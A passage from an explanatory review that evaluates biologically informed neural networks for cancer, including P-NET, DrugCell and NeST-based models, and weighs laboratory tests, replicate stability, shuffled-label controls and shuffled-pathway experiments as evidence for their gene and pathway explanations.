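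Together, the experiments are good evidence that prostate cancer cells with working p53 depend on MDM4. The evidence that MDM4 explains resistance in patients is weaker, because freeing p53 could slow many kinds of cells, whether or not they resist treatment, and the knockout experiment had no low-ranked gene for comparison. The paper's abstract also describes FGFR1 as validated in the laboratory, but the knockout and drug experiments targeted MDM4. The related hits the paper names from the earlier screen are FGFR2, FGFR3 and FGF6.

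A low rank from P-NET is poor evidence that a gene doesn't matter, because the network may miss a real signal. In later work from the same group, *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025) write that the kind of data these networks need to perform well is still poorly understood. They expected inherited variants to improve P-NET's predictions, but had no principled way to tell whether the network would detect that signal.

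### DrugCell's drug combinations

Kuenzi and colleagues ranked DrugCell's cell processes by their RLIPP scores for each drug. They used the rankings to look for synergistic drug pairs, whose combined effect is greater than expected from their separate effects.

The reasoning was that a tumour cell may be able to sustain an essential function through either of two pathways, so blocking both can kill the cell while blocking only one does limited harm. If the first drug blocks one pathway, a process that ranks highly for that drug may be the other pathway, because its state determines how well the cell withstands the drug. The second drug is then chosen to act on a target in that process.

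They first tried this with paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug. The top-ranked process was "response to cAMP", and several others near the top concerned glucose. The team therefore combined paclitaxel with 2-deoxyglucose, which blocks glucose breakdown. In A427 cancer cells, the combination worked substantially better than either drug alone. That result alone doesn't establish synergy, because two drugs that act independently would also do more together than either does alone.

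The second-ranked process concerned ubiquitin, a tag that marks proteins for destruction. Bortezomib blocks that destruction, but when the team combined it with paclitaxel, the two drugs worked against each other. Kuenzi and colleagues explain this by citing earlier evidence that the ubiquitin system restrains glucose breakdown. That may be right, but it means that helpful and harmful combinations both count as support for the ranking. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know which to expect, and the ranking doesn't indicate this.

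A larger test used a public database covering every pairing of 25 drugs on 39 cell lines. Pairs that DrugCell nominated from its top five processes had significantly higher synergy scores than random pairs or pairs from the bottom five. This is more convincing than the paclitaxel result because it covers many predictions and includes low-ranked processes. But some drugs may combine well with almost any partner. If the processes they target tend to rank highly for every drug, the nominated pairs would score well even if the rankings contained nothing specific to the first drug. Repeating the test with the rankings swapped between drugs would show whether this explains the result.

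Etoposide, which damages DNA, was one of the 25. DrugCell ranked the PI3K and ERK signalling pathways highly for it, and both were long familiar to cancer researchers. Drugs against these pathways acted synergistically with etoposide in most of the cell lines, while bortezomib, whose target DrugCell had not ranked highly, did not. The team saw the same pattern when they disabled genes in another cell line.

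In the etoposide analysis, Kuenzi and colleagues also approximated this part of the network with a logical rule based on mutations in six genes. Earlier studies had connected only two of them with the response to etoposide. Each gene alone predicted the response weakly, with an odds ratio below 2 (1 means no association), while the full rule had an odds ratio of 7.8. However, the knockouts targeted other genes in the two pathways, so the four new genes still need their own test.

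Another experiment, in breast cancer cells, shows how hard it can be to design a test that could produce evidence against the model. The team disabled each drug's target along with genes from the drug's five top-ranked processes. For trametinib and olaparib, this killed more cells than disabling the target along with genes from random processes. For nutlin-3, there was no significant difference. Kuenzi and colleagues say they expected this, because nutlin-3 activates p53, whereas the experiment removed it. That explanation is correct, but it means the nutlin-3 experiment could not have properly tested the ranking. Disabling MDM2, the protein that nutlin-3 blocks, would have been a closer match.

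The team also used data on human tumours growing in mice. For six drugs, DrugCell's rankings separated effective from ineffective combinations with an AUC of 0.75. One successful pair was abraxane, a form of paclitaxel, with gemcitabine. Oncologists already used this combination against pancreatic cancer, so the result shows only that the method can recover a good treatment that was already known.

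Kuenzi and colleagues applied DrugCell to 221 patients with metastatic breast cancer. Those predicted to respond to at least one of two types of drug lived for 48.2 months, compared with 33.6 months for the others. The analysis had no comparison group of patients who received neither type, so DrugCell may have identified patients with a better outlook under any treatment. In AZoLifeSciences' *Experimental AI platform predicts best approach to cancer treatment* (2020), Jisoo Park, one of DrugCell's developers, cautioned that about 1,200 cell lines don't represent the full variety of cancers. She hoped to test the model prospectively in clinical studies.

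### Protein assemblies and CDK4/6 inhibitors

CDK4 and CDK6 are proteins that push a cell to start copying its DNA. Drugs that block them, such as palbociclib, have improved the treatment of a common form of breast cancer. But tumours shrink measurably in fewer than half of patients, and nearly all patients eventually develop resistance. To find out why, Park, Silva and colleagues built a DrugCell-style network and trained it on the responses of 947 cell lines to palbociclib (*A deep learning model of tumor cell architecture elucidates response and resistance*, 2024).

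They replaced the Gene Ontology with NeST, a hierarchy of protein assemblies, which are groups of proteins that bind to each other or otherwise work together. An algorithm found these groups in laboratory data on protein interactions, so the hierarchy doesn't depend on curators documenting each process. The network uses 131 assemblies and 718 genes that clinical tests or studies already measure.

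Eight "core" assemblies were important and largely distinct. One regulates CDK activity and contains the drug's targets, so it serves as a check on the method. Others concern the response to DNA damage, growth-factor signalling, and PML bodies (structures in the cell nucleus). Another, "histone-mediated transcription regulation", contains 15 proteins, several of which turn genes up or down by altering how DNA is packaged. Earlier studies had linked members of this assembly to the drugs' effects, but the roles of two of its genes, KAT6A and TBL1XR1, were less clear.

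Park and colleagues tested the assemblies as groups before turning to single genes. They used an existing screen in which researchers had disabled each gene in breast cancer cells treated with palbociclib. Genes that changed the cells' growth were more concentrated in the core assemblies than in randomly chosen assemblies with low scores (p = 0.005). The difference disappeared in a screen without palbociclib, so it wasn't simply due to genes that every cell needs. But larger assemblies tended to have higher importance, so the two groups may also have differed in size.

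The team then ran a new screen that disabled genes in pairs, each including CDK4 or CDK6. The screen covered six of the core assemblies well enough to test them, and disrupting any of the six tended to help the cells grow. Based on both screens, Park and colleagues consider seven of the eight assemblies validated.

In patients' tumours, the genes of the histone assembly more often have extra copies than damage, so the team also tested overproduction, choosing the five genes whose extra copies best predicted resistance. In lung cancer cells treated with palbociclib, overproducing KAT6A or TBL1XR1 raised the share of cells copying their DNA about 2.5-fold, and overproducing RUNX1 raised it 1.5-fold. The team reports no such effect for TERT, and couldn't test MYC because the cells already produced so much of it. Three successes in four tests are more informative than a single success, although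 breast cancer cells would have been more relevant.

The evidence from patients is more limited. Among 67 people who received a CDK4/6 inhibitor, those the model predicted to be sensitive died at about a fifth of the rate of those predicted to be strongly resistant (hazard ratio 0.21, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.91). That interval is compatible with a reduction as small as 9% or as large as 95%. In 172 tumour samples growing in mice, the hazard ratio for tumour growth was 0.53 (0.30 to 0.97).

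Unlike the DrugCell study, this one had a comparison group, 159 patients who received hormone treatment alone. Among them, the predictions were not significantly related to survival. Park and colleagues conclude that the model predicts the response to the drug rather than survival in general. That conclusion requires evidence that the effect differs between the two groups, which a significant result in one and a non-significant result in the other don't provide.

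These survival results are also weak evidence about the assemblies, because a random forest, which has no assemblies, predicted the response to palbociclib in cell lines about as well. A model can therefore identify the right patients without representing the biology correctly. The laboratory screens are better evidence for the explanation.

*Baseline cell cycle and immune profiles indicate CDK4/6 inhibitor response* (Tzetzo, Schultz and colleagues, 2025) offers partial support from a different group of patients. It compared tumours from people whose cancer progressed within 6 months of treatment with tumours from people who went more than 23 months without progression. Cell-cycle genes were more active in the early-progression group, which fits the importance of the CDK assembly. Growth-factor signalling was more active in the group that did well, but Park and colleagues cite studies that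 link alterations in one family of growth-factor receptors to resistance. Both findings may be true, because gene activity and genetic alterations are different measurements, but the claim that growth-factor signalling matters is vague enough to fit either one.

### Two cohorts, two lists of pathways

*Biologically Informed Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Omic Integration, Pathway Activity Inference* (Avelar, Ou-Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that combines up to six kinds of molecular data on breast tumours, including gene activity, mutations and protein levels. The model compresses each tumour's data into one score per pathway and learns by reconstructing the original data from these scores. The scores can then help estimate a patient's survival or identify which of five subtypes a tumour belongs to.

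Using a version with gene activity alone, the team picked the most informative pathway for each subtype. In TCGA, the five were sphingolipid metabolism, ABC transporters (proteins that pump substances out of cells), the breakdown of three amino acids, the production of chondroitin sulphate, and ether lipid metabolism. In METABRIC, a second collection of breast tumours, only sphingolipid metabolism was selected again. The other four were tryptophan metabolism, p53 signalling, glutathione metabolism and mismatch repair.

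The displaced pathways still ranked 8th, 3rd, 19th and 2nd out of 186, so the rankings agree far better than chance. But a physician who reads only the top five would get a different account of breast cancer from each collection. Avelar and colleagues cite studies supporting pathways from both lists.

One of these citations shows how loosely such support can fit a claim. They cite a study in which women with higher blood levels of these amino acids had a lower risk of breast cancer, and suggest that reduced breakdown of the amino acids may be linked to the progression of the disease. But reduced breakdown should raise blood levels. Blood and tumours can differ, so the suggestion may still be correct, but the study hardly supports it.

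Avelar and colleagues checked some findings in METABRIC, a collection of patients the model hadn't trained on. The score for amino-acid breakdown separated patients with better and worse survival in both TCGA and METABRIC. Seven genes also did so in TCGA, and four of those did in METABRIC. The researchers couldn't repeat the check for the version of the model that combines several kinds of data, because METABRIC lacks some of those kinds. They report no laboratory test of any pathway, so the findings remain associations.

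### Why agreement with the literature is weak evidence

Agreement with earlier studies supports a pathway ranking only if a wrong ranking would agree with them less. Suppose that published papers support 95% of the pathways a model relies on and 90% of all pathways. Finding support for all five pathways on a list would then favour a faithful ranking over a random one by a factor of only (0.95/0.90)⁵ = 1.3. If just 20% of all pathways had support, the factor would be about 2,400. These percentages are invented, but the first case is probably closer to the truth for cancer, because researchers have looked for a connection between cancer and nearly every process in the cell.

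The same bias affects the ranking, because well-studied genes tend to score higher, and P-NET corrects for this only in extreme cases. There are also more papers to cite about these genes afterwards. With NeST, the selection starts earlier. Its builders kept assemblies in which tumours have unusually many mutations, and the network then used only genes from clinical panels and studies. Park and colleagues find "ample literature support" for many of their core assemblies, but they might have found it for most of the other 123 too.

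The wording of a term also affects the search. For trametinib, which blocks the protein made by the gene MAP2K1, one of DrugCell's top processes was "labyrinthine development", the growth of part of the placenta. This puzzled Kuenzi and colleagues until they looked at the term's genes, which included MAP2K1 and others from the same signalling pathway. A reader who searched only for the term would have dismissed a result that had plenty of support in research on its genes. But if researchers look up the genes only when the name seems wrong, they can find support for almost any term.

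Chance agreement is less likely when the list of correct answers exists before the search. Kuenzi and colleagues checked DrugCell's rankings against such a list for 60 drugs, using genes that an earlier analysis had reported as predictors of response. DrugCell's top process contained such a gene for 4 drugs, and its top ten did for 14. The rankings could still be right, since DrugCell predicted the response to most of the drugs better than the earlier markers did. But the overlap is far below the near-total agreement that researchers tend to report when they start with a ranking and then look for papers. For studies without such a list, a fair alternative is to give a reviewer a mixture of high-ranked and low-ranked terms, without the ranks, and see whether the reviewer finds more support for the high-ranked ones.

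### What one confirmed gene says about the rest

An experiment on MDM4 is better evidence than a paper about MDM4 because the experiment could have failed. But the team chose MDM4 from more than 12,000 gene and pathway units in P-NET, partly because its biology made sense. Even if they had picked it at random from the highly ranked genes, one success in one attempt would be consistent with a success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. Researchers would need to test many high-ranked genes to estimate the rate, and low-ranked genes as well to judge whether the ranking helped. The screens for the CDK4/6 model came closest to this.

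A successful experiment doesn't show how the network made its predictions, because it tests only what a gene does in cells. Extra copies usually affect a whole stretch of a chromosome, so tumours with more copies of MDM4 tend to have more copies of neighbouring genes too. Knocking out MDM4 would have slowed the cells even if P-NET had relied on one of those neighbours, or had used MDM4 only as a sign of a heavily rearranged genome. Conversely, if a network relies on a gene that merely accompanies the real cause, a faithful explanation will include that gene, but the laboratory test will fail.

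Confirming a gene provides even less evidence about the pathway units above it. MDM4's effect on p53 was known before P-NET, and the cells would have responded the same way if the network had passed the signal through an unrelated pathway that includes the gene. Testing those units requires measuring the processes they represent. Kuenzi and colleagues did this for some of DrugCell's processes by comparing their states with laboratory measurements of protein levels and phosphorylation. Most of these states correlated well with the measurements. For example, the state of "regulation of MAPK cascade" correlated with the phosphorylation of ERK, a protein that this cascade activates.

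## Do the same concepts stay important when the model is retrained?

Researchers usually explain a single trained network. Retraining the same model on the same data from different random starting weights produces a replicate network, which can predict equally well but rank different concepts at the top. P-NET's developers tested the gene MDM4 in the laboratory because of the model's ranking. If a replicate would have ranked other genes above MDM4, their choice of experiment depended partly on chance.

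### Why equally good networks disagree

*Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* (Fortelny and Bock, 2020) used simulated data to study the problem, so it was known which genes mattered. The networks resemble other ontology-constrained networks, but most hidden units represent single proteins instead of processes. Gene activity enters the network and passes through transcription factors and signalling proteins to a receptor on the cell's surface, the reverse of the route a signal takes in a living cell.

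To get a unit's importance score, they compute the model's prediction once with the unit's activation raised by 0.001 and once with it lowered by 0.001 from its original value, then divide the difference by 0.002. They ignore the score's sign because it is arbitrary, since reversing the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights can leave the network's predictions unchanged.

In one simulated network, two units, A and B, carried the same information about the outcome. Fortelny and Bock trained the network 90 times and found that when A had a high score, B tended to have a low one (correlation −0.79).

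This happens because the prediction depends only on what A and B contribute together. Suppose the correct output is 2, and each unit carries a signal of 1. The network can multiply A's signal by 2 and B's by 0, do the reverse, or multiply both by 1. All three give the right answer, and which one training finds depends on the random starting weights.

Fortelny and Bock used an L2 penalty, which doesn't favour the even split over using A alone if we ignore the activation functions. Each signal passes through two weights, one into the unit and one out of it, and these multiply. The smallest penalty for getting 2 from A alone is 2 + 2 = 4, with a weight of √2 on both links. The even split uses four weights of 1, so its penalty is also 4.

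Dropout on hidden units breaks this tie. In the simulations, training switched off each hidden unit 30% of the time. If A produces the whole output, the output falls from 2 to 0 whenever A is off, and the average squared error is 0.3 × 2² = 1.2. If A and B each contribute 1, the output falls to 1 when only one is off (42% of the time) and to 0 when both are off (9%), so the average squared error is 0.42 × 1² + 0.09 × 2² = 0.78. Because this error is lower, training favors the even split. With dropout, the correlation between the two scores rose to 0.99.

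However, dropout makes the scores agree without showing which route a cell uses. If a cell relied only on protein A, and B merely varied with it, dropout would still give the two proteins similar scores.

**Dropout on inputs** addresses a different fault, which is that units receiving more predictive genes may not score higher than units receiving fewer. Fortelny and Bock simulated three units that each received several predictive genes and three that each received only one. Ordinary training gave both groups similar scores. When 30% of the inputs are dropped at random, a unit with one predictive gene loses its signal 30% of the time, while a unit with five loses all of them only 0.2% of the time. The network therefore relies more on the units with several predictive genes, and in the simulation these units scored higher than the others.

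**Control inputs** measure the effect of uneven wiring, which dropout doesn't remove. In a third simulation, Fortelny and Bock linked unit A to two units in the layer below and unit B to eight. They made every gene equally predictive, but B still scored higher than A. They then compared each unit's score on the simulated data of interest with its score on the control inputs, to see how much of the first score the wiring could explain.

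They also tested the method on 1,735 real immune cells, where the task was to tell whether the T cell receptor had been stimulated. With 10% dropout, the median correlation between the scores of two replicates rose from 0.737 to 0.912, while the AUC barely changed (0.984 without dropout and 0.982 with it). However, the comparison with control inputs left the T cell receptor off the list of important proteins. The receptor's unit sits at the top of the network, where every signal has to pass through it, so it got the highest possible score with both real and control data.

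### Fifty replicates of P-NET

Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, ran similar checks on P-NET, whose published importance scores came from one fixed set of random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices). They reproduced those scores, then trained 50 replicates with other seeds. The replicates predicted about as well as the original, so there was no reason to trust the published ranking over any replicate's ranking.

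Many units had similar scores in the replicates, but a considerable number didn't. In the fifth and sixth layers, the published network's top unit ranked second in the replicates. This small change matters more to someone planning an experiment around the top unit than to someone reading the top five.

DTox, which predicts whether a chemical is toxic, was much less stable. Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained replicates on the same 500 compounds and found correlations between their importance scores that ranged from 0.98 to −0.98. The almost exact reversal at −0.98 may come from scores whose signs flipped, since two networks that had settled on different concepts would be unlikely to produce it. Even then, a reader who relied on the signs would get opposite explanations from two equally good models.

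The paper recommends averaging scores over replicates. This makes sense for research on a disease, where no single network matters. Averaging is riskier for explaining a hospital's model, because two replicates may use different pathways, and each one's scores may describe it accurately. If the hospital runs only one of them, the average over 50 could describe a calculation that its model doesn't perform. The hospital could avoid this by averaging the predictions of all 50 networks too.

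Replicates also understate the uncertainty about a disease because they are all trained on data from the same patients. Avelar and colleagues found mostly different top pathways in a second collection of breast tumours, a difference that retraining on the first collection with more random starts could not have revealed.

### Two controls for bias

A unit can score highly in every replicate for reasons unrelated to the disease. Esser-Skala and Fortelny use the term "network bias" for high scores that come from a unit's position in the network, and they measured this bias with two controls.

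For the first, they replaced the patients' data with artificial inputs. Every gene had a mutation and extra copies in every advanced tumour, and neither in any primary tumour. Any single gene was then enough to predict the diagnosis, and the networks reached an AUC close to 1. Since all the genes were equally informative, differences between the scores could come only from the network's structure.

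For the second, they kept the real genetic data but assigned the diagnoses at random. A network can memorise accidental patterns in such data, but these don't help with new patients, and the AUC on the test set was close to 0.5.

The importance scores were reproducible across 51 networks in both controls. A pathway can therefore rank near the top every time, even in networks that have learned nothing about cancer. If P-NET's developers had trained 50 replicates and reported only the pathways that always scored highly, their list would still have reflected some of this bias.

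The two controls measure slightly different things. Scores from shuffled labels correlated at 0.48 with the real scores, compared with 0.25 for scores from artificial inputs. One likely reason is that shuffling preserves the differences between genes. A gene altered in many tumours is more useful to a network for memorising random labels than a gene that almost never changes. The artificial inputs remove these differences and leave only the network's wiring. Shuffled labels are therefore the broader control, but a high score under them may not be due to the network's structure.

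P-NET's top units also scored much higher with the real data than with artificial inputs, which suggests that the data contributed a lot. Further down the ranking, many units scored as high or higher with artificial inputs. With shuffled labels, the scores were about as large as the real ones, even for some of the top units.

The paper doesn't say whether each replicate in the second control got its own shuffled labels. If all 51 networks shared one set of random labels, a gene that happened to match those labels would score highly in all of them, and its score would look like a reproducible bias.

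### Why correcting for direct links isn't enough

P-NET already divides the scores of its most connected units by their degree, the number of direct links. The bias remained after this correction because a unit's score also depends on its place in the wider network.

Two measures describe that place. A unit's reachability is the number of units from which a signal can reach it, counting the unit itself. Its betweenness is, roughly, the number of shortest routes between other units that pass through it. The toy network from earlier has four genes, the terms "mismatch repair" and "base-excision repair", their parent "DNA repair", and an output unit:

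| Unit | Degree | Reachability | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch repair | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| DNA repair | 3 | 7 | 6 |

"Mismatch repair" and "DNA repair" each have two incoming links and one outgoing link, so a correction for degree treats them the same. But "mismatch repair" receives information from only two genes, while "DNA repair" receives it from all four.

In P-NET, nodes' importance scores correlated strongly with their reachability and betweenness, and less with their degree. Esser-Skala and Fortelny found the same pattern with shuffled labels, when no process could matter, so the pattern doesn't depend on broad processes really mattering more.

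### Differential scores

To correct for the bias, they first put all the scores on a common scale with quantile normalisation, which keeps the order within each set of scores but gives every set the same values. The highest score in each set becomes the average of the highest scores, the second-highest becomes the average of the second-highest, and so on. They then subtract each unit's average score with shuffled labels from its average score with real labels.

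Here is an invented example with three genes and one network of each kind:

| Gene | Real labels | Shuffled labels | Real, normalised | Shuffled, normalised | Differential score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 7 | −2.5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4.5 | −2.5 |

Gene A's normalised score is 7 with real labels (the average of 9 and 5) and 2 with shuffled labels (the average of 3 and 1). Its differential score is 7 − 2 = 5, so it is more important than expected from the bias. Gene B scored higher with real labels than with shuffled ones (6 against 5), but its differential score is negative because it ranks first with shuffled labels and only second with real ones.

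This normalisation always makes the differential scores add up to zero, so if some genes have positive scores, others must have negative ones, even if the network makes good use of all of them.

In P-NET, AR had a strongly positive differential score, MDM4 a positive one, and TP53 a negative one. Esser-Skala and Fortelny conclude that AR and MDM4 are specific to the disease, and that TP53 ranks high because of bias. They note that TP53 takes part in many processes and is known to distort analyses of biological networks.

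The result for AR is reassuring because the gene has an established role in prostate cancer. The result for MDM4 is a weak test of the correction, because P-NET had already ranked the gene highly without it. The negative score for TP53 means its high rank in P-NET is poor evidence for a role in the disease, but other studies have established that role. The correction can therefore hide a gene that matters, as with the T cell receptor.

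It is also unclear how much of TP53's control score comes from the wiring. Every gene in P-NET has the same three inputs, so all genes have the same reachability. TP53's score with shuffled labels could come from its many links to pathways, or from TP53 mutations being common in cancer, which gives the network an easy way to tell patients apart.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET to recognise metastatic tumours in four other groups of patients, one each for lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer, with between 717 and 1,668 samples per group. The raw importance scores for different cancers had correlations of 0.55 to 0.83, so an explanation for breast cancer looked much like one for lung cancer. With differential scores, the correlations fell to between −0.02 and 0.47.

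The lower correlations fit the claim that the correction removes a shared bias. But adding random noise to the scores would also lower the correlations, and so would removing biology that the cancers really share. A match between differential scores from the new prostate group and those from P-NET's original patients would be more convincing, since a good correction should preserve agreement about the same disease.

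### Has practice changed?

Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 earlier models of this kind. Only BIOS's developers had trained replicates, and only DTox's developers had compared their explanations with those from models trained on shuffled labels. DTox still turned out to be very unstable, which shows why a model needs both checks.

More researchers now use such checks, but they still have no common standard. Selby and colleagues, in a 2025 review, call for systematic tests of whether pathway explanations are robust. They describe DeepBINN, whose developers compare how pathways rank when training is repeated from different random starts. Some other developers restrict weights to positive values, which fixes the direction of a unit's effect.

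*A Permutation-Based Approach Applied to Biologically Informed Neural Networks* (Kraljevic, 2025) uses shuffled labels to build a statistical test for each GO term. The thesis compares two types of lung cancer, with 49 and 68 samples. Kraljevic grouped genes with similar activity into clusters and trained a network on each cluster with the real labels, then trained others with 250 different shuffles. Like the shuffling test in ConceptTracer, this one estimates how often a term would score as highly by chance. Kraljevic fitted a smooth curve to the shuffled scores instead of counting how many were as high, which allows smaller p-values but depends on choosing the right curve.

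The resulting ranking agreed better with conventional enrichment analysis than raw importance scores did. With all the samples, the ranking's AUC for identifying the terms significant in that analysis was 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the raw scores. This is a modest success, since both methods depend on the same GO annotations.

Part of the gain may also come from how Kraljevic combined the clusters. He kept the lowest value for any term that appeared in several clusters, so terms in many clusters had more chances to look significant. The best single cluster reached an AUC of only 0.71. The real score in each test also comes from one network, so retraining could still change the result.

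Networks without ontology wiring have the same problem. Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, trained such networks to recognise influenza infection in human lung cells. The dataset had 60 samples, with measurements of proteins, fats and other small molecules. The networks classified the test samples perfectly in every run, but some molecules ranked near the top by importance in one run and below the median in another.

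Claborne and colleagues ran enrichment analysis on each network's ranking of molecules, and the top ten GO terms also tended to differ between runs. Translating molecules into processes therefore didn't make the explanation stable, as it would have if the networks had only been swapping one molecule for another from the same process.

The task was unusually easy. A random forest given only the top 10% of the molecules still had an average AUC of at least 0.98, so many different explanations could have supported the same predictions. The team also varied the size of the networks' layers, which may account for some of the disagreement. They advise training a network several times and checking how much the scores vary before choosing molecules to study.

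In *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework* (2026), P-NET's developers, Glettig, Zhou and colleagues, measure stability by comparing the 20 most important genes from different runs. They use the Jaccard index, which is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists that share 15 genes contain 25 different genes, so their index is 15/25 = 0.6. P-NET and other sparse networks were more stable than a dense network, but much less stable than random forests and support vector machines. P-NET predicted slightly better than those two methods, so a hospital may have to choose between better predictions and a more consistent list of genes.

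Glettig and colleagues divide each pathway's average importance score by its standard deviation across runs. Some pathways' scores were far more consistent in P-NET than in a network with random links, and the team takes this as a sign that P-NET's connections represent relevant biology. But Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that P-NET's scores were also consistent when the labels were shuffled, and Glettig and colleagues report no such control.

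One of its results shows why the control matters. Glettig and colleagues trained the new version to predict whether cancer cells have a TP53 mutation. As expected, the three most consistent pathways in the lowest pathway layer included a p53-dependent response to DNA damage. They also included "trafficking of AMPA receptors", which involves receptors on nerve cells and has no obvious connection to p53. This pathway's consistency may reflect a real link to p53 or just its position in the network. Retraining can't distinguish between the two, but a run with shuffled labels could show whether the pathway still scores highly when there is nothing to learn.

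## Does the biology in the wiring matter, or only its sparsity?

Training P-NET on shuffled diagnoses shows how it ranks pathways when there is nothing to learn. Researchers can also keep the real diagnoses and shuffle the ontology, to test whether the biology in the wiring improves accuracy. Wiring a network with an ontology groups related genes, but it also removes around 99% of the possible links, which by itself helps to prevent memorisation. Removing links at random might help as much. If it does, the accuracy of an ontology-constrained network is not evidence that the biology helped.

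### Fifteen models with shuffled pathways

Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, compared published models with copies of the same models that had random pathway links. They record the links in a matrix with a row for each gene and a column for each pathway, where $a_{ij}$ is 1 if gene $i$ belongs to pathway $j$ and 0 otherwise. The shuffled matrix $a'$ has to satisfy

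$$\sum_i a'_{ij} = \sum_i a_{ij} \quad \text{for every pathway } j$$

so each pathway keeps its number of genes, but not the genes themselves. In the toy network, "mismatch repair" has MLH1 and MSH6, and "base-excision repair" has OGG1 and NTHL1. After a shuffle, the first might have MLH1 and NTHL1, and the second MLH1 and OGG1. Each term still has two genes and the network still has four gene links, but MLH1 now belongs to both terms and MSH6 to neither.

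The paper's introduction describes a systematic evaluation of 20 models, the number in its overview of the field, but the team ran 15 because two had no usable code and three lacked the necessary data. Most of the 15 are networks with masked links. A few instead arrange the genes into graphs or images according to their pathways, and for those the team shuffled the graph or image.

Each model ran 20 times with real links and 20 times with shuffled links, with a new random division of the samples into 80% for training and 20% for testing each time. No model did significantly better with real pathways, and three did significantly better with random ones: PathDNN, DeepKEGG and MPVNN. Six of the 15 results were as follows:

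| Model | Task | Measure | Real links | Shuffled links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathDNN | Drug response | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| MPVNN | Cancer survival | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| P-NET | Resistant prostate cancer | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| PASNet | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 |

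R² is the share of the variation the model explains, and the C-index is the share of patient pairs it orders correctly by survival. P-NET has a range of values because the team shuffled its gene–pathway links, pathway–pathway links, or both.

These results are too weak and too mixed to show that biology makes the models worse. The three wins for random links are tiny. Any two of the 20 training sets share about 80% of their samples, so the runs aren't independent and the p-values are probably too small. MPVNN's average covers ten types of tumour with very different results. Shuffling raised the C-index from 0.651 to 0.746 for colorectal cancer but lowered it from 0.710 to 0.598 for liver cancer. Real links did better in three types and random links in six.

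The more important result is that real pathways never did better, though the models aren't equally good tests of this. PASNet hardly predicts survival with either set of links, and its AUC varied by about 0.067 between runs, so a small benefit from real pathways would have been easy to miss. Shuffling PINNet's pathways didn't change its AUC, but the model also has a fully connected branch that receives every gene, and shuffling leaves that branch intact. P-NET is a better test because its wiring is strict and it predicts well.

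A single shuffle could be unusually good by luck, so Caranzano and colleagues made 30 more for each of the five models that ran quickly enough (PINNet, BINN, DeepKEGG, PathCNN and PASNet) and ran each shuffle 20 times. The original shuffles were typical of these.

They also removed the genes that best separated the patient groups, a few at a time, in case these strong signals were hiding a benefit of the pathways. Accuracy fell, but the real and shuffled versions stayed about equally accurate.

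The shuffle changes more than the biology, however. PathDNN's genes belong to 8.4 pathways on average, but half of them belong to three or fewer, because a minority of genes have very many links. The shuffle spreads the links evenly, so nearly every gene ends up with between 3 and 15. Many genes that had only a few routes to the output gain several more, which might account for PathDNN's slightly better result. A stricter control would swap links in pairs. If gene A belongs to pathway 1 and gene B to pathway 2, A moves to 2 and B to 1, so every gene and every pathway keeps its number of links.

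### Is the amount of sparsity special?

An ontology might still help by supplying the right number of links, even if it doesn't matter which genes they connect. To test this, Caranzano and colleagues randomly deleted between 60% and 99% of the possible links in the five faster models. The pathway databases typically leave out 97–99% of them, although DeepKEGG's links for microRNAs, short molecules that regulate genes, are much denser.

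The ontology's level of sparsity was never clearly the best. For BINN and DeepKEGG, another level did significantly better (p ≤ 1.4 × 10⁻⁷). The team compared the levels on the test data, which makes the top-scoring level look better than it is, and they note that anyone building a model should choose the level on separate validation data.

They recommend treating sparsity as a setting to tune. This is good advice for accuracy, but it makes explanations worse, because a builder has to add false links to get more than the ontology contains or drop true ones to get fewer.

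The paper's title also claims more than its main experiment shows. Comparing real links with random ones at the same sparsity shows that these models don't need the biology. It doesn't show that sparsity makes them accurate, which would require a comparison with dense networks. For P-NET, such a comparison suggested that sparse wiring helps mainly when there are few patients.

### Gene rankings survive, but pathway names don't

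The team then asked whether the shuffled models still found genes already associated with disease. In PINNet, genes from a database of Alzheimer's research had significantly higher importance scores than other genes, whether the links were real or shuffled. DeepKEGG's 100 most important features for liver cancer included 21 known tumour genes when the model used real pathways and 20 when it used random ones.

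A network with shuffled links can still pick out plausible genes, because shuffling changes the links above a gene but leaves the gene's own measurements in the input. If the gene's activity separates patients from healthy people, training can use that signal through whichever unit the gene connects to. A list of plausible genes therefore can't show that a network benefited from its ontology.

The counts are also hard to interpret without a baseline, because the paper doesn't report how many of DeepKEGG's 2,200 liver cancer features are in the tumour database. If a fifth of them are, 100 features picked at random would include about 20. The counts also don't show that the two versions found the same genes. Caranzano and colleagues compared the complete rankings for PASNet and BINN, and the correlations between the real and shuffled versions were 0.4 and 0.56, respectively. They call the first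 "moderate to strong", which seems too strong a description. Replicates with identical wiring can also disagree, so we'd need the correlation between two replicates with real links to know how much of the difference comes from the shuffle.

However, if a pathway unit called "mismatch repair" receives a random set of genes, its name is wrong. PathCNN, for example, assigns importance scores to whole pathways instead of genes, so the team couldn't compare its explanations. Anyone who wants an explanation in terms of biological processes therefore needs the real ontology, even if it adds nothing to accuracy.

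But a shuffled network would still produce an explanation. DeepLIFT would rank its pathway units as usual, and the ranking would list familiar names, some of which a doctor would no doubt find convincing even though they were wrong. The main consequence of the shuffling results for clinical use is that good predictions can't be a reason to believe the names if a network with false names predicts just as well.

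### Evidence in favour of real links

One study of P-NET reached the opposite conclusion about accuracy. In *Reusability report*, Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023) trained 30 networks with P-NET's real Reactome links and 30 with shuffled links, keeping the number of weights the same. The shuffled networks had a significantly lower area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a network finds more of the resistant tumours with fewer false alarms.

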